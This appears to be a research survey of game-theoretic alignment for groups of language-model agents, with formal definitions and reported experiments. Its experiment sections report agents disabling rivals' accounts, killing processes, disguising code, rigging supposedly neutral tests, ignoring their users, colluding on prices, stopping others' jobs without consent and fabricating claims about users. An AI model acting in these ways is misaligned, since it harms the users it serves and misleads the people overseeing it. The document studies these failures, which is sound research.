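# Game-theoretic formulations of alignment for groups of interacting language models

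## What does it mean to align a group of language models, in the terms of game theory?

Aligning a language model usually means getting one system to do what its users and developers intend. Game-theoretic formulations extend this aim to several language models that act in the same environment, each for its own user or on its own task. The result for each model depends on what the others do. Researchers describe the situation as a game, which consists of the players, the choices open to them, and a score for each player under every possible result. They then work out which results are stable, how good those results are for everyone, and whether changing the scores would make a better result stable. An *agent* here is a language model that chooses actions (messages, tool calls, demands on a shared resource) for a user or a task.

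### A shared rate limit

Coding agents often reach their model through one account with a provider, which caps how many requests the account may send per minute. In *HiveMind*, Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026) started 11 such agents at once on a single account. Three crashed on dropped connections or server errors and lost their work, each after using about 45,000 tokens (the fragments of text by which providers bill). The provider had enough capacity to serve all 11 one after another. The researchers estimate that starting the agents five seconds apart would have prevented all three crashes.

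Retries can turn a brief overload into a lasting one. When a provider refuses a request, an agent normally waits a moment and sends it again, which is sensible for its own task. *ContinuityBench* (2026) traces what happens when 100 sessions switch at the same moment to a backup provider that accepts 15 requests a minute. The provider accepts a handful and refuses the rest. The refused sessions all wait exactly 2.0 seconds, retry together and use up the limit again, so it never has time to recover. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which agents managed job queues for a system with finite bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote background programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run the system received 2.4 million job requests and accepted 117.

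Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that aligning every agent with the person it acts for does not prevent conflict if those people's interests diverge.

### Players, payoffs and equilibria

The standard definitions below follow *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (Apt and Schäfer, 2011). A game has $n > 1$ *players*. Each player $i$ simultaneously picks an *action* $s_i$ from its set of available actions, and these actions together form an outcome $s = (s_1, \dots, s_n)$. Each player tries to maximize its *payoff*, a number $p_i(s)$ given by the function $p_i$. A game differs from $n$ unrelated decisions because each player's payoff depends on everyone's actions.

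An outcome is a *Nash equilibrium* if no player can gain by changing its own action alone. Writing $s_{-i}$ for the actions of everyone except $i$, the condition is

$$p_i(s_i, s_{-i}) \ge p_i(s'_i, s_{-i})$$

for every player $i$ and every alternative action $s'_i$. Equilibrium is a claim about stability only. It carries no promise that the outcome is any good.

*Social welfare* measures how good an outcome is for the group. Here it is the sum of the payoffs, $SW(s) = \sum_i p_i(s)$, though other measures exist and some give weight to fairness. A *social optimum* is an outcome with the highest social welfare. Two ratios compare welfare at the optimum with welfare at equilibrium. The *price of anarchy* is welfare at the social optimum divided by welfare at the worst Nash equilibrium, and the *price of stability* uses the best Nash equilibrium instead. A ratio of 1 means that the equilibrium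 has the same welfare as the optimum.

Researchers cannot read a payoff function directly from a language model, so they supply one. They can state it as an instruction in the prompt, have the agent rank candidate actions by a score before choosing one, as *Socially-Weighted Alignment* (Mumcu and Yilmaz, 2026) does, or use it as the reward in training. An instruction fixes the payoffs least firmly, because models' choices in classic games change with the wording of the prompt, as *A Survey on Large Language Model-Based Social Agents in Game-Theoretic Scenarios* (Feng, Dou and colleagues, 2024) highlights.

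### The Prisoner's Dilemma

In this example, two agents have just had a request refused. Each can cooperate by waiting or defect by retrying at once. The payoffs are illustrative, and the first number in each cell is agent 1's payoff.

| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Agent 1 defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If agent 2 cooperates, agent 1 gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If agent 2 defects, agent 1 gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Agent 1 gets more by defecting in both cases, so defection *dominates* cooperation. The same holds for agent 2, so both defect and get 1 each. Welfare is 4 when both cooperate, 3 when one defects and 2 when both defect, so the only Nash equilibrium is the outcome with the lowest welfare. Because there is only one equilibrium, the price of anarchy and the price of stability are both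 4/2 = 2.

In this matrix, defecting raises an agent's own payoff by 1 and lowers the other agent's by 2, whatever the other agent does. The defector's own payoff does not include this larger loss.

A *social dilemma* is a game in which each agent gains by acting selfishly, but all of them lose if they all do so. Hammond and colleagues give a low-stakes example in which an AI assistant reserves a table at every restaurant in town within minutes so that its user can decide later. This is convenient for one user, but if everyone in the city had such an assistant, the restaurants would be fully booked and empty. In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach and Law (2026) describe a fleet of a hundred fishing boats that hears a radio warning of whales. Ninety boats turn back, and the ten that carry on come home with the catch. Bariach and Law worry about what the other ninety captains will do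 the next morning, having seen that turning back left them with nothing.

The incentives favor a dominant strategy, but a given model may not choose it. In early experiments surveyed by Feng and colleagues, GPT-3.5 tended towards fairness and cooperation in games of this kind. More recently, Anthropic had agents play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which they could talk to each other. The agents settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same time.

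### The public goods game

The public goods game extends the dilemma to any number of agents and any degree of cooperation. Each of $n$ agents starts with an amount $b$ and chooses how much of it, $s_i$, to put into a common pot. The pot grows by a factor $c$, larger than 1 but smaller than $n$, and everyone receives an equal share of it whether or not they paid in:

$$p_i(s) = b - s_i + \frac{c}{n}\sum_{j} s_j$$

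A player who contributes one unit gets back $c/n$, which is less than 1, while the group as a whole receives $c$, which is more than 1. Contributing nothing is therefore the dominant action, but the social optimum is for everyone to contribute everything.

With five agents, $b = 10$ and $c = 2$, each agent ends up with 20 if all contribute fully and 10 if all free-ride. If one agent free-rides while the other four contribute fully, the free-rider ends up with 26 and the contributors with 16 each. The price of anarchy and the price of stability both equal $c$, which is 2 here.

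Shared budgets have much the same structure, except that agents take from a shared pool, whereas in the formula they contribute to it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an organisation that gives a team of agents a fixed pool of API credits each day. Each agent advances its own task by spending freely and has no incentive to conserve credits.

Apt and Schäfer note that multiplying every payoff by the same positive number leaves the prices of anarchy and stability unchanged, but adding a constant does not. For example, adding 2 to every entry in the Prisoner's Dilemma above turns it into a public goods game with two agents, $b = 3$ and $c = 4/3$, in which each agent gives all or nothing. The incentives stay the same, but the price of anarchy falls from 2 to 4/3. Payoffs for language models usually come from scoring rules with an arbitrary zero, so a price of anarchy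 computed from them means little until someone specifies what a payoff of zero represents.

### Conflict, coordination failure and plain error

Many bad group outcomes are not social dilemmas. Hammond and colleagues separate failures among agents with different goals from failures among agents with the same goal, and distinguish both from failures caused by incompetence. They also include collusion, where agents cooperate too well and harm outsiders. A useful test is to ask what one agent could gain by acting differently while the others do not change their behavior.

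In a *conflict of interest*, an agent gains by leaving the good outcome. For example, when both agents cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, either can raise its payoff from 2 to 3 by defecting.

In a *coordination failure*, agents are stuck in a bad outcome because none can reach the good one alone, though none would leave the good one if they were there. Suppose two agents exchange files and each must write in a new format or an old one. They get 2 each if both use the new format, 1 each if both use the old, and nothing if the formats differ. Both-new and both-old are Nash equilibria, because an agent that switches alone gets nothing. The price of stability is 1 and the price of anarchy is 2. Unlike the Prisoner's Dilemma, this game has a good equilibrium, but the agents may not reach it.

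Agents with a common goal can also fail to coordinate without being stuck in any equilibrium. Hammond and colleagues, who use the broader term *miscoordination*, trained one GPT-3.5 model on American driving rules, under which cars pull right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull left. Together the two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for untrained copies. Identical agents have the opposite problem, because they cannot easily act differently from one another. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents had up to eight jobs to complete. Giving each agent a different number raised the average for one model, Sol, from 6.00 jobs to 7.25, and for Gemini from 5.04 to 7.25. Giving all nine the same number did not have this effect, and it made Sol's results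 worse. A third model, Haiku, made the same choice whatever it received. The numbers did not change any payoffs, but in the Sol and Gemini groups they gave otherwise identical agents a reason to do different things.

The remaining case is *plain error*, in which an agent does worse, by its own payoff, than it could have done with the information and tools it had. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave each of several users a separate agent and had the agents share a budget or a booking. Some losses came from conflicting requests, but others came from plain error. Agents spent the shared budget on jobs that never finished, and they checked out a group order before reading messages that other agents had already sent them.

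Changing payoffs addresses conflict of interest directly. If each agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma valued its partner's payoff as much as its own, cooperating would give it 4 instead of 3 when the partner cooperates, and 3 instead of 2 when the partner defects, so cooperation would dominate. The same change would not get the two agents stuck on the old file format to switch, because their interests already agree. It also would not make an agent read its messages, though it might give the agent more reason to. There is still a case for concentrating on incentives, because Hammond and colleagues expect failures among agents with the same goal to shrink as models get better at communicating and at reasoning about each other. Conflict, however, may get worse, because a more capable agent can pursue a selfish advantage more effectively.

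Telling the causes apart in a real incident is harder. The 11 coding agents look like a case of missing coordination, since starting five seconds later would hardly have set an agent back and might have saved it from crashing. The flooded job queue looks more like a social dilemma, since an agent that asked less often while the rest asked 30 times a second would presumably have got fewer jobs through. Anthropic, however, treats it as a failure of conformity, in which copies of one model in similar circumstances make the same bad decision together. The flood fits either account, and a run in which a single agent slowed down and somebody counted its accepted jobs would help decide between them.

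### Games that align a single model

A larger literature also uses the terms "alignment" and "Nash equilibrium", but for a different purpose. To fit a language model to human preferences, developers usually train a reward model that gives each answer a single score, then train the language model to score highly. A single score cannot represent circular preferences. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) construct a population in which two thirds of people prefer answer 2 to answer 1, two thirds prefer answer 1 to answer 3, and two thirds prefer answer 3 to answer 2. A tiny shift in that population makes the reward-model approach choose one answer exclusively.

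Their alternative is a game between two policies, which are rules that assign probabilities to possible answers. The first policy's payoff is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers its answer to the second policy's answer, and the second policy's payoff is one minus that probability. At the Nash equilibrium, the two policies are the same, and no other policy's answers are preferred to theirs more than half the time. In the circular example, the equilibrium policy gives each answer with probability one third. Munos and colleagues approximate this policy by training the model against an opponent, such as a blend of the model's current and original versions, and using the probability that the model's answer is preferred as the reward.

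When a two-player game is used to train a single model, the opponent serves only for training and is not deployed. The two payoffs always add up to 1, so every outcome has the same social welfare and no social dilemma can arise. In a group of agents, all the players remain after training and act for different people, and their total payoff can rise or fall.

Most game-theoretic work on alignment has been about aligning a single model. In their survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) call the two-player game the most common formalisation and list about a dozen successors to Nash learning. They treat games among several parties separately, and in many of those the players are groups of people who might misreport their preferences to influence a single model in their favour.

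## How well do groups of current models do when nobody changes their payoffs?

When nobody changes their payoffs, groups of current language models usually do worse than they could, but selfishness explains only part of the shortfall. In experiments from 2026, agents also failed to agree on a plan, overlooked messages, and left problems they had noticed for someone else to fix. A social weight, which adds a share of the group's welfare to an agent's own payoff, would probably fix only some of these failures.

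### Two-player games with fixed payoffs

Conflict and coordination failure are easiest to tell apart when researchers set the payoffs themselves. Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this for 1,535 scenarios in *GT-HARMBENCH*. They started from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of about 1,600 risks, and had GPT-5.1 rewrite the risks involving several parties as two-player games with two actions each. In one scenario, a defense minister decides whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival state faces the same choice. A model reads each side's story separately and recommends an action for that side. The sides cannot exchange messages, and each game lasts one round. The outcome counts as a success if it has the highest sum of payoffs.

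Besides the Prisoner's Dilemma, the main games are:

- **Chicken**: pressing on pays if the other side yields, but is disastrous if neither does.
- **Battle of the Sexes**: both sides want to match, but each prefers a different option.
- **Stag Hunt**: a risky action is best if both take it and worst for anyone who takes it alone.
- **Coordination**: any match is equally good.

The table gives the percentage of successes when two copies of the same model play each other. The last column also includes 28 scenarios without conflict, which nearly every model got right.

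| Model | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Battle of the Sexes | Stag Hunt | Coordination | All games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98 | 92 | 68 | 70 | 91 | 87 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84 | 87 | 44 | 84 | 78 | 81 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 75 | 90 | 66 | 72 | 92 | 79 |
| GPT-4o | 79 | 88 | 45 | 72 | 66 | 76 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77 | 71 | 37 | 79 | 73 | 72 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 66 | 89 | 48 | 39 | 81 | 67 |
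| GPT-5.1 | 44 | 89 | 54 | 55 | 84 | 64 |
| GPT-5.2 | 59 | 91 | 40 | 31 | 81 | 63 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18 | 91 | 57 | 85 | 89 | 63 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 49 | 66 | 23 | 64 | 85 | 59 |
| Qwen3 8B | 27 | 36 | 40 | 85 | 67 | 48 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9 | 79 | 57 | 31 | 92 | 46 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8 | 87 | 50 | 26 | 85 | 46 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2 | 54 | 50 | 20 | 88 | 35 |
| Qwen3 30B | 13 | 44 | 28 | 38 | 50 | 33 |
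| **Average** | 47 | 77 | 47 | 57 | 80 | 61 |

These models all date from 2025 or earlier. Capability does not predict their ranking. For example, Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, did better than GPT-5.2.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both copies cooperated in 47% of scenarios and both defected in 32%. In most of the rest, one cooperated and the other defected. These failures to cooperate are conflicts of interest, which a social weight is meant to resolve.

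The Stag Hunt failures are different. The two copies reached one of the two equilibria in 76% of scenarios. They reached the best outcome in 57% and the safe equilibrium, which both like less, in about 19%. Settling on the safe equilibrium is a coordination failure. In most of the other 24%, their choices did not match. GPT-5.2 reached the safe equilibrium about 42% of the time. Battle of the Sexes mixes the two causes, because each copy tends to insist on its own favorite outcome. Pairing different models raised success there by 6 points, apparently because they did not all insist in the same way.

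Overall, though, pairs of different models did 6 points worse than pairs of the same model, and 13 points worse in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The most cooperative models lost the most. Claude 4.5 Opus dropped by 44 points in the Prisoner's Dilemma when its partners were other models, many of which defected.

The wording of the prompt also strongly affects the results. When Cobben and colleagues added the numerical payoffs to the stories, the success rate in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken fell by 10.6 points on average. When they removed the stories and left only the numbers, both models defected in 91% of Prisoner's Dilemmas. Much of the cooperation therefore came from how the models interpreted the story. In effect, some models were already giving weight to other people's welfare, but how much depended on the prompt.

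### One agent for each user

In deployed systems, agents take many actions and nobody hands them a payoff table. *Worse Together*, the study of shared budgets and bookings introduced earlier, comes closer to this. Paliskara and colleagues compared a coordinator, meaning one agent that serves every user, with a team in which each user has a separate agent. They ran 77 scenarios, usually 20 times each, on up to five models: Qwen3.8-max, two versions of GPT-5.6 (sol and terra), and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. The scenarios belong to four environments:

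- **API key**: between 4 and 16 researchers share an overnight token budget that cannot pay for all their jobs.
- **Merge queue**: four users each want a code change in the next release, but one or two test machines cannot check them all in time.
- **Clinic**: 17 to 52 callers share a full calendar. An agent with an urgent patient has to move a routine appointment and then rebook the displaced patient.
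- **Personal assistant**: a group shares a food order or a booking, and one user has made a particular request, such as having only side dishes so that the others can eat properly.

The table shows results for the two Claude models when the team's agents could message each other.

| Environment | Score (%) | Opus 5 coordinator | Opus 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
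| API key | value of finished jobs, relative to the best possible | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Merge queue | value of merged changes, relative to the best possible | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic | urgent patients booked in time, with any displaced patient rebooked | 84 | 71 | 74 | 65 |
| Personal assistant | runs that honored the request | 88 | 44 | 75 | 37 |

Without a message channel, the API key teams fell to 7% for Opus 5 and 2% for Sonnet 5, and the personal assistant teams rarely honored the request. But in the clinic, teams without messages did at least as well as teams with them for four of the five models, including Opus 5 (81% without, 70% with). The clinic's calendar and patient notes already let agents see what others had done, so messages may have added more distraction than information.

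The coordinator has every user's request in one context, so its lead over the team combines the effects of missing information, poor coordination and conflicting interests. Telling these causes apart requires looking at the details of each environment.

**API key.** This looks like a social dilemma, since the budget is too small and each agent represents one user. But many agents did nothing. Jobs start automatically, so an idle agent lets its user's jobs keep drawing from the budget rather than holding them back. This could be free-riding or inattention, and the outcome looks the same either way. Lower scores were associated with idleness, and especially with the budget wasted on unfinished jobs, as mentioned earlier.

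Adding a team lead with no jobs of its own raised every Claude team's score by 13 to 57 percentage points, where 100% is the best possible value. Scores rose even when the lead could only give advice, which suggests that the agents had lacked a plan more than the willingness to follow one. The experiment does not establish this, however, because the users also told their agents to go along with the lead's decision, which removed some of the conflict.

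The GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times and Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. Scoring runs by the sum of job values therefore rewards this behavior, even though the users whose jobs were stopped would presumably object.

In the **merge queue**, the agents' notes already included instructions to "land the highest-value set" and let the least critical change slip. This rough verbal form of concern for the group was not enough. For any two merged changes, the team put the more valuable one first only 19–49% of the time, compared with 97–100% for the coordinator.

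Paliskara and colleagues then gave the agents a charter telling them to treat the four changes as one release and rank them by value. In the hardest scenario, with a single test machine, this raised Opus 5 from 65% to 81% but Sonnet 5 only from 55% to 58%. In the two easier scenarios, the effect ranged from a 5-point loss to a 3-point gain. Defining value as the harm each user had described, divided by the testing time still needed, raised Opus 5 to 100% in the hardest scenario but Sonnet 5 only to 59%.

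When the agents were given the release manager's actual ranking, Opus 5 reached 97% and Sonnet 5 reached 67%. Adding an instruction that the owner of the last change should stand down raised Sonnet 5 to 95%. These variants had only about five runs per scenario, but the results fit the explanation that the agents needed to know whose work mattered most and who should give way, and couldn't work out either from a general wish for a good release.

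**Clinic.** Most of the shortfall here looks like plain error. When the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, at least one agent eventually had all of them in 80% of the cases that Opus 5 missed. Opus 5 tended to book a later day, while Sonnet 5 often offered a waitlist place or self-care advice. Three added instructions told agents to insist on a same-day visit, to act on information from other callers, and to book before ending the call. None of these changed how much an agent valued other patients, but together they raised Opus 5 teams from 71% to 95% and Sonnet 5 teams from 65% to 92%, above the coordinators, which were not given the instructions.

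**Personal assistant.** In 94–99% of the team runs that ended in an order or booking, someone had sent the request to the agent that placed it, but the message had reached that agent's context by the time it acted in only 47–67%. A software check that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages rescued 73% of failed Opus 5 runs and 62% of failed Sonnet 5 runs. Repeating the runs without the check rescued 46% and 30%.

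Even with the request in view, teams honored it only 56–68% of the time, so unread messages explain only part of the problem. In 65–77% of runs, depending on the model, at least one agent made an edit that went against the request, for example by removing an item the user had asked for. House rules against changing other people's items helped, but 73% of Opus 5 runs and 58% of Sonnet 5 runs still contained such an edit. Some of these failures may come from conflict, with each agent improving its own user's order, but conflict less easily explains the fabricated claims about users in more than half of the Claude runs.

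### Teams that share a goal

Teams of agents can behave worse than a single agent even when all the agents have the same task, which removes the conflict between users. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared one coding agent with a team of one manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model. The comparison covered five models, with about 30 runs of each setup per model.

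In the first task, the agents built a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of cases, and the business goal was to keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both goals, so the agents had to trade one off against the other. Mythos Preview was the most capable model in the study, and its team caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than its single agent. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

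In the second task, the agents built a news recommender that had to attract views while avoiding misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest safety gap here, at 3 points, while the other models lost 12 to 17. A model's record as a single agent, or as a team on another task, was therefore a poor guide to how safe its team would be. In both tasks, less safe programs did better on the business goal, so the team's result reflects a different trade-off more than a failure to do the job. Whether total welfare fell depends on how one weighs harms such as a missed case of sepsis against the business gains.

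Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, in which members of a group each leave a problem to the others. Coders in teams tested the finished program on real data less often. When they found that it missed patients, they more often ignored this, explained it away or said that someone else should fix it. The gap averaged 24 points across the models. It fell to 4 points when the researchers controlled for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it, so these behaviors account for 84% of the gap. On the recommender they account for only 16%, which is not statistically significant. The analysis is correlational, because the researchers observed these behaviors rather than assigning them.

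Many natural remedies were unreliable, including group chats and several forms of mutual review. In the most effective one, the manager wrote a safety specification before dividing up the work, and one coder became safety lead, with authority to change any file. Together, these two measures raised the team's score by 32 points in the sepsis task, more than enough to close the gap, and recovered about 8 of 12 points in the recommender task. Appointing a safety lead alone raised the score by 26 points in the first task and about 1 in the second. With an independent ethics lead in place of the safety lead, the combination also worked best when Opus 4.1 teams wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients.

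One failed remedy, which bears directly on social weights, was to tell every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system and should fix any problem it saw. This did not close the sepsis gap, but making one named agent responsible often did.

If each coder's payoff was the quality of the finished program, ignoring a known fault was a mistake, because fixing it would have raised that payoff. If its payoff was the completion of its own module, giving more weight to the whole program should have helped. The instruction to every coder was an attempt to do this. It failed, but a sentence in a prompt is a weak way to set a payoff, and training might work better.

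### Incompatible orders, pooled facts and price-fixing

The sharpest conflicts appear in Anthropic's August 2026 experiments. Three copies of one Claude model were each told to rewrite the same program in a different language, without knowing about the others. They soon assumed that someone was obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly killed rival processes, and disguised their own code as another agent's. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes with each model. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its episodes, while in most Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 episodes the conflict ended by force or did not end.

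Only one language can be chosen, so no outcome satisfies all three users. But a fight that leaves the program unusable is worse for everyone than a settlement, much as in the game of Chicken. A social weight could give the agents a reason to stop fighting, but it would not determine which language they choose. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents held a performance contest and the losers stopped following their users' instructions. The Rust agent had looked for tests that would seem neutral but favor Rust.

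In another experiment, four agents chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they shared favored the wrong option, but each agent also had private facts that favored the right one. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time, while groups of Mythos 5 agents were right about 85% of the time and groups of other models 17–36%. The groups erred because the agents failed to pool what they knew. The agents already wanted the same thing, so a social weight would change nothing.

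Price-setting shows the opposite problem. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell goods with identical wholesale costs, each trying to maximize its own profit. They agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private channel. When they had no direct channel, they still matched prices to the penny by watching a public list. The sellers solved their social dilemma at the buyers' expense, and a social weight that counted only the sellers would make this collusion worse.

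### Larger groups

Adding agents often made coordination harder. In API key teams of four, 82% of GPT-5.6-sol agents and 66% of Sonnet 5 agents took at least one action. In teams of 16, those shares were only 25% and 10%. Paliskara and colleagues used different scenarios for different team sizes, so differences between the scenarios may explain some of this drop.

Anthropic varied group size more directly by having swarms of 10 to 80 agents build a computer game over 12 hours. For Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the share of proposed code changes that made it into the game fell steeply as swarms grew. At 80 agents, they opened 876 and 980 proposals and closed few. Agents running Opus 4.8 or Mythos Preview got most of their proposals accepted, but mainly by staying out of each other's files. Only Sonnet 5 combined shared work with a high acceptance rate. These results fit what Hammond and colleagues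 expect, which is that coordination failures will shrink as models improve, although the sepsis results show that a more capable model can also have a larger gap.

A large group is not always at a disadvantage. A swarm of 45 Mythos Preview agents found 266 software vulnerabilities, while separate agents working in parallel found 21 and used about a quarter as many tokens. Roughly half of the swarm's finds were outside the code that the separate agents were told to search. Within that code, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per vulnerability. The agents did not depend on each other's work, so if one missed a vulnerability, the others' results were not affected.

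### From simulations to deployed systems

These experiments don't measure how often groups of agents fail in ordinary use, because the researchers chose situations in which failure was likely, with either budgets that could not cover demand or pairs of goals that no program could meet. Many real budgets more than cover demand. For the clinic, Paliskara and colleagues also screened scenarios to make sure that a Sonnet 5 coordinator could handle them, which favors the coordinator in the comparison.

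Nearly all the groups consisted of copies of one model, and copies tend to make the same mistakes. Anthropic expects more varied behavior outside the laboratory, where agents have different histories and come from different developers. Variety could prevent some collective mistakes, but the mixed pairs in *GT-HARMBENCH* suggest it could also expose cooperative agents to selfish ones. That benchmark cannot test whether reputation or repeated dealings would restrain the selfish agents, because its models give advice once and never interact again.

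Some results also depend on the software around the agents and on how closely users watch them. The personal assistants failed so often partly because a message could arrive too late for the agent to read before ordering, so a different messaging system would give a different failure rate. The simulated users were mostly busy elsewhere, whereas a real user might notice a bad order and cancel it. On the other hand, the remedy that worked most often was to put one agent in charge, and when agents from unrelated users share a resource, nobody may have the authority to appoint one.

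## How is concern for the group written into an agent's payoff?

A social weight can be used without anyone in charge, because each agent still chooses for itself. Economists and computer scientists included such weights in the payoffs of people, firms and drivers long before language-model agents existed. They used several notations, which are more similar than they look.

### One payoff in four notations

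Let $p$ be an agent's private payoff, $W$ the sum of all private payoffs and $n$ the number of agents. Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011), in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, suggest that Ledyard may have published the first payoff that includes concern for the group, in *Public Goods* (1993), a survey of laboratory experiments. Later researchers varied the formula. Apt and Schäfer add a share of $W$ to $p$, while Chen and colleagues take a weighted average of the two. Chen and Kempe (2008), in *Altruism, selfishness, and spite in traffic routing*, gave drivers a cost that combines their own travel time with the delay they cause others. Apt and Schäfer write this as a blend of $p$ and $W/n$, the form that Mumcu and Yilmaz later adopted for language models. Caragiannis and colleagues (2010) blend $p$ with $W - p$, the total payoff of everyone else.

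The table uses one letter per form, sometimes different from the one in the original. The last column gives the smallest weight at which mutual cooperation is an equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section.

| Payoff | Used by | Weight on own payoff | Weight on each other agent's payoff | Needed in the Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p + \alpha W$ | Apt and Schäfer | $1 + \alpha$ | $\alpha$ | $\alpha = 1$ |
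| $(1-\gamma)p + \gamma W$ | Chen and colleagues | $1$ | $\gamma$ | $\gamma = 1/2$ |
| $(1-\lambda)p + \lambda W/n$ | Mumcu and Yilmaz | $1 - \lambda + \lambda/n$ | $\lambda/n$ | $\lambda = 2/3$ |
| $(1-\xi)p + \xi(W-p)$ | Caragiannis and colleagues | $1 - \xi$ | $\xi$ | $\xi = 1/3$ |

Multiplying a payoff by a positive number never changes which action is best. Dividing the second formula by $1-\gamma$ and the third by $1-\lambda$ therefore leaves the incentives alone and puts both in the form $p + \alpha W$, with

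$$\alpha = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} = \frac{\lambda}{n(1-\lambda)}$$

The fourth formula rearranges to $(1-2\xi)p + \xi W$. Dividing by $1-\xi$ gives the second formula, with $\gamma = \xi/(1-\xi)$. This works for $\xi$ up to 1/2. At 1/2 the agent maximizes $W$ alone, and above 1/2 it values other agents' payoffs more than its own, which the other three formulas do not allow.

The Prisoner's Dilemma shows that the four numbers in the last column are one requirement. Defecting from mutual cooperation raises an agent's private payoff from 2 to 3 and lowers total welfare from 4 to 3. With the payoff $p + \alpha W$, cooperating is at least as good if

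$$2 + 4\alpha \ge 3 + 3\alpha$$

which means $\alpha \ge 1$. The conversions then give $\gamma = 1/2$, $\lambda = 2/3$ and $\xi = 1/3$. Defecting gains the agent 1 and costs its partner 2, so the two effects cancel when the partner's payoff counts half as much as the agent's own.

At $\alpha = 1$, each agent gets 6 if its partner cooperates and 3 if its partner defects, whatever it does itself. The agents are therefore indifferent between cooperating and defecting, and all four outcomes are equilibria. When $\alpha > 1$, mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium.

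Of the four, $\gamma$ is the easiest to interpret, because it is the weight an agent gives to another agent's payoff when its own has weight 1. With a fixed $\lambda$, an agent gives less weight to each of the others' payoffs as the group grows. When $\lambda = 1/2$, another agent's payoff counts 1/3 as much as the agent's own in a pair, 1/6 as much in a group of five and 1/101 as much in a group of a hundred. A developer who tunes $\lambda$ on a small team and keeps the same value for a large one therefore changes the agents' preferences.

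The λ form has a practical advantage, though, because it works as a pool. Each agent keeps a share $1-\lambda$ of its private payoff, puts the rest into a shared pool and receives an equal part of that pool, so the new payoffs still add up to $W$. With $\lambda = 2/3$, a lone defector keeps 1 of its 3 points and gets 1 back from the pool, which gives it 2, the same as if it had cooperated. If payoffs are credits or money, a platform could implement this with transfers. Under the other forms, as written, the new payoffs usually add up to more than the group earned.

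In all four, $W$ counts only private payoffs, since including agents' concern for one another would make the definition circular. Chen and colleagues let each agent have its own weight. Rahn and Schäfer (2013), in *Bounding the Inefficiency of Altruism Through Social Contribution Games*, also study payoffs with a separate weight for every pair, so that an agent can care about its teammates but not about strangers. In the extreme case, an agent's payoff is $W$ itself, as when *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) trains some of its agents on the sum of both players' rewards.

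### The selfishness level

Apt and Schäfer define the *selfishness level* of a game as the smallest $\alpha$ at which some social optimum is a Nash equilibrium. It measures how much concern for the group a designer has to add. In some infinite games no smallest such $\alpha$ exists, and the level is the infimum.

To calculate it, start from a social optimum and consider one agent's best reason to leave. Suppose a deviation raises the agent's private payoff by $g$ and lowers total welfare by $L$. With the payoff $p + \alpha W$, the agent gains $g$ and loses $\alpha L$, so it stays if

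$$\alpha \ge \frac{g}{L}$$

Apt and Schäfer call this ratio the *appeal factor* of the deviation. The optimum is an equilibrium only if $\alpha$ is at least as large as the largest appeal factor among all agents' profitable deviations. This largest appeal factor is the game's selfishness level if there is only one social optimum. If there are several, the selfishness level is the smallest of their largest appeal factors, because the designer needs only one optimum to be stable.

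The argument fails if an agent can gain by moving from one social optimum to another. Then $L$ is zero, and no weight on welfare will stop the agent from deviating. In a finite game, the selfishness level is finite exactly when there is at least one social optimum from which no agent can gain by moving to another. This always holds when the game has only one social optimum.

**Prisoner's Dilemma with $n$ players.** Each agent that cooperates pays a cost $c$ and gives a benefit $b$ to every other agent. Defecting from full cooperation saves $c$ and takes $b(n-1)$ from the others, so the selfishness level is

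$$\frac{c}{b(n-1)-c}$$

With $b = 2$, $c = 1$ and two agents, the level is 1, as before. With five agents, a defector gains 1 while the other four lose 8 in total. Welfare falls by 7, so the level is 1/7, or $\gamma = 1/8$. The dilemma gets milder as the group grows because each cooperative act helps more agents.

**Public goods game.** An agent that withholds one unit keeps 1 and loses its share $c/n$ of the return, where $c$ is now the factor by which the pot grows. The group loses $c - 1$. The level is therefore

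$$\frac{1-c/n}{c-1}$$

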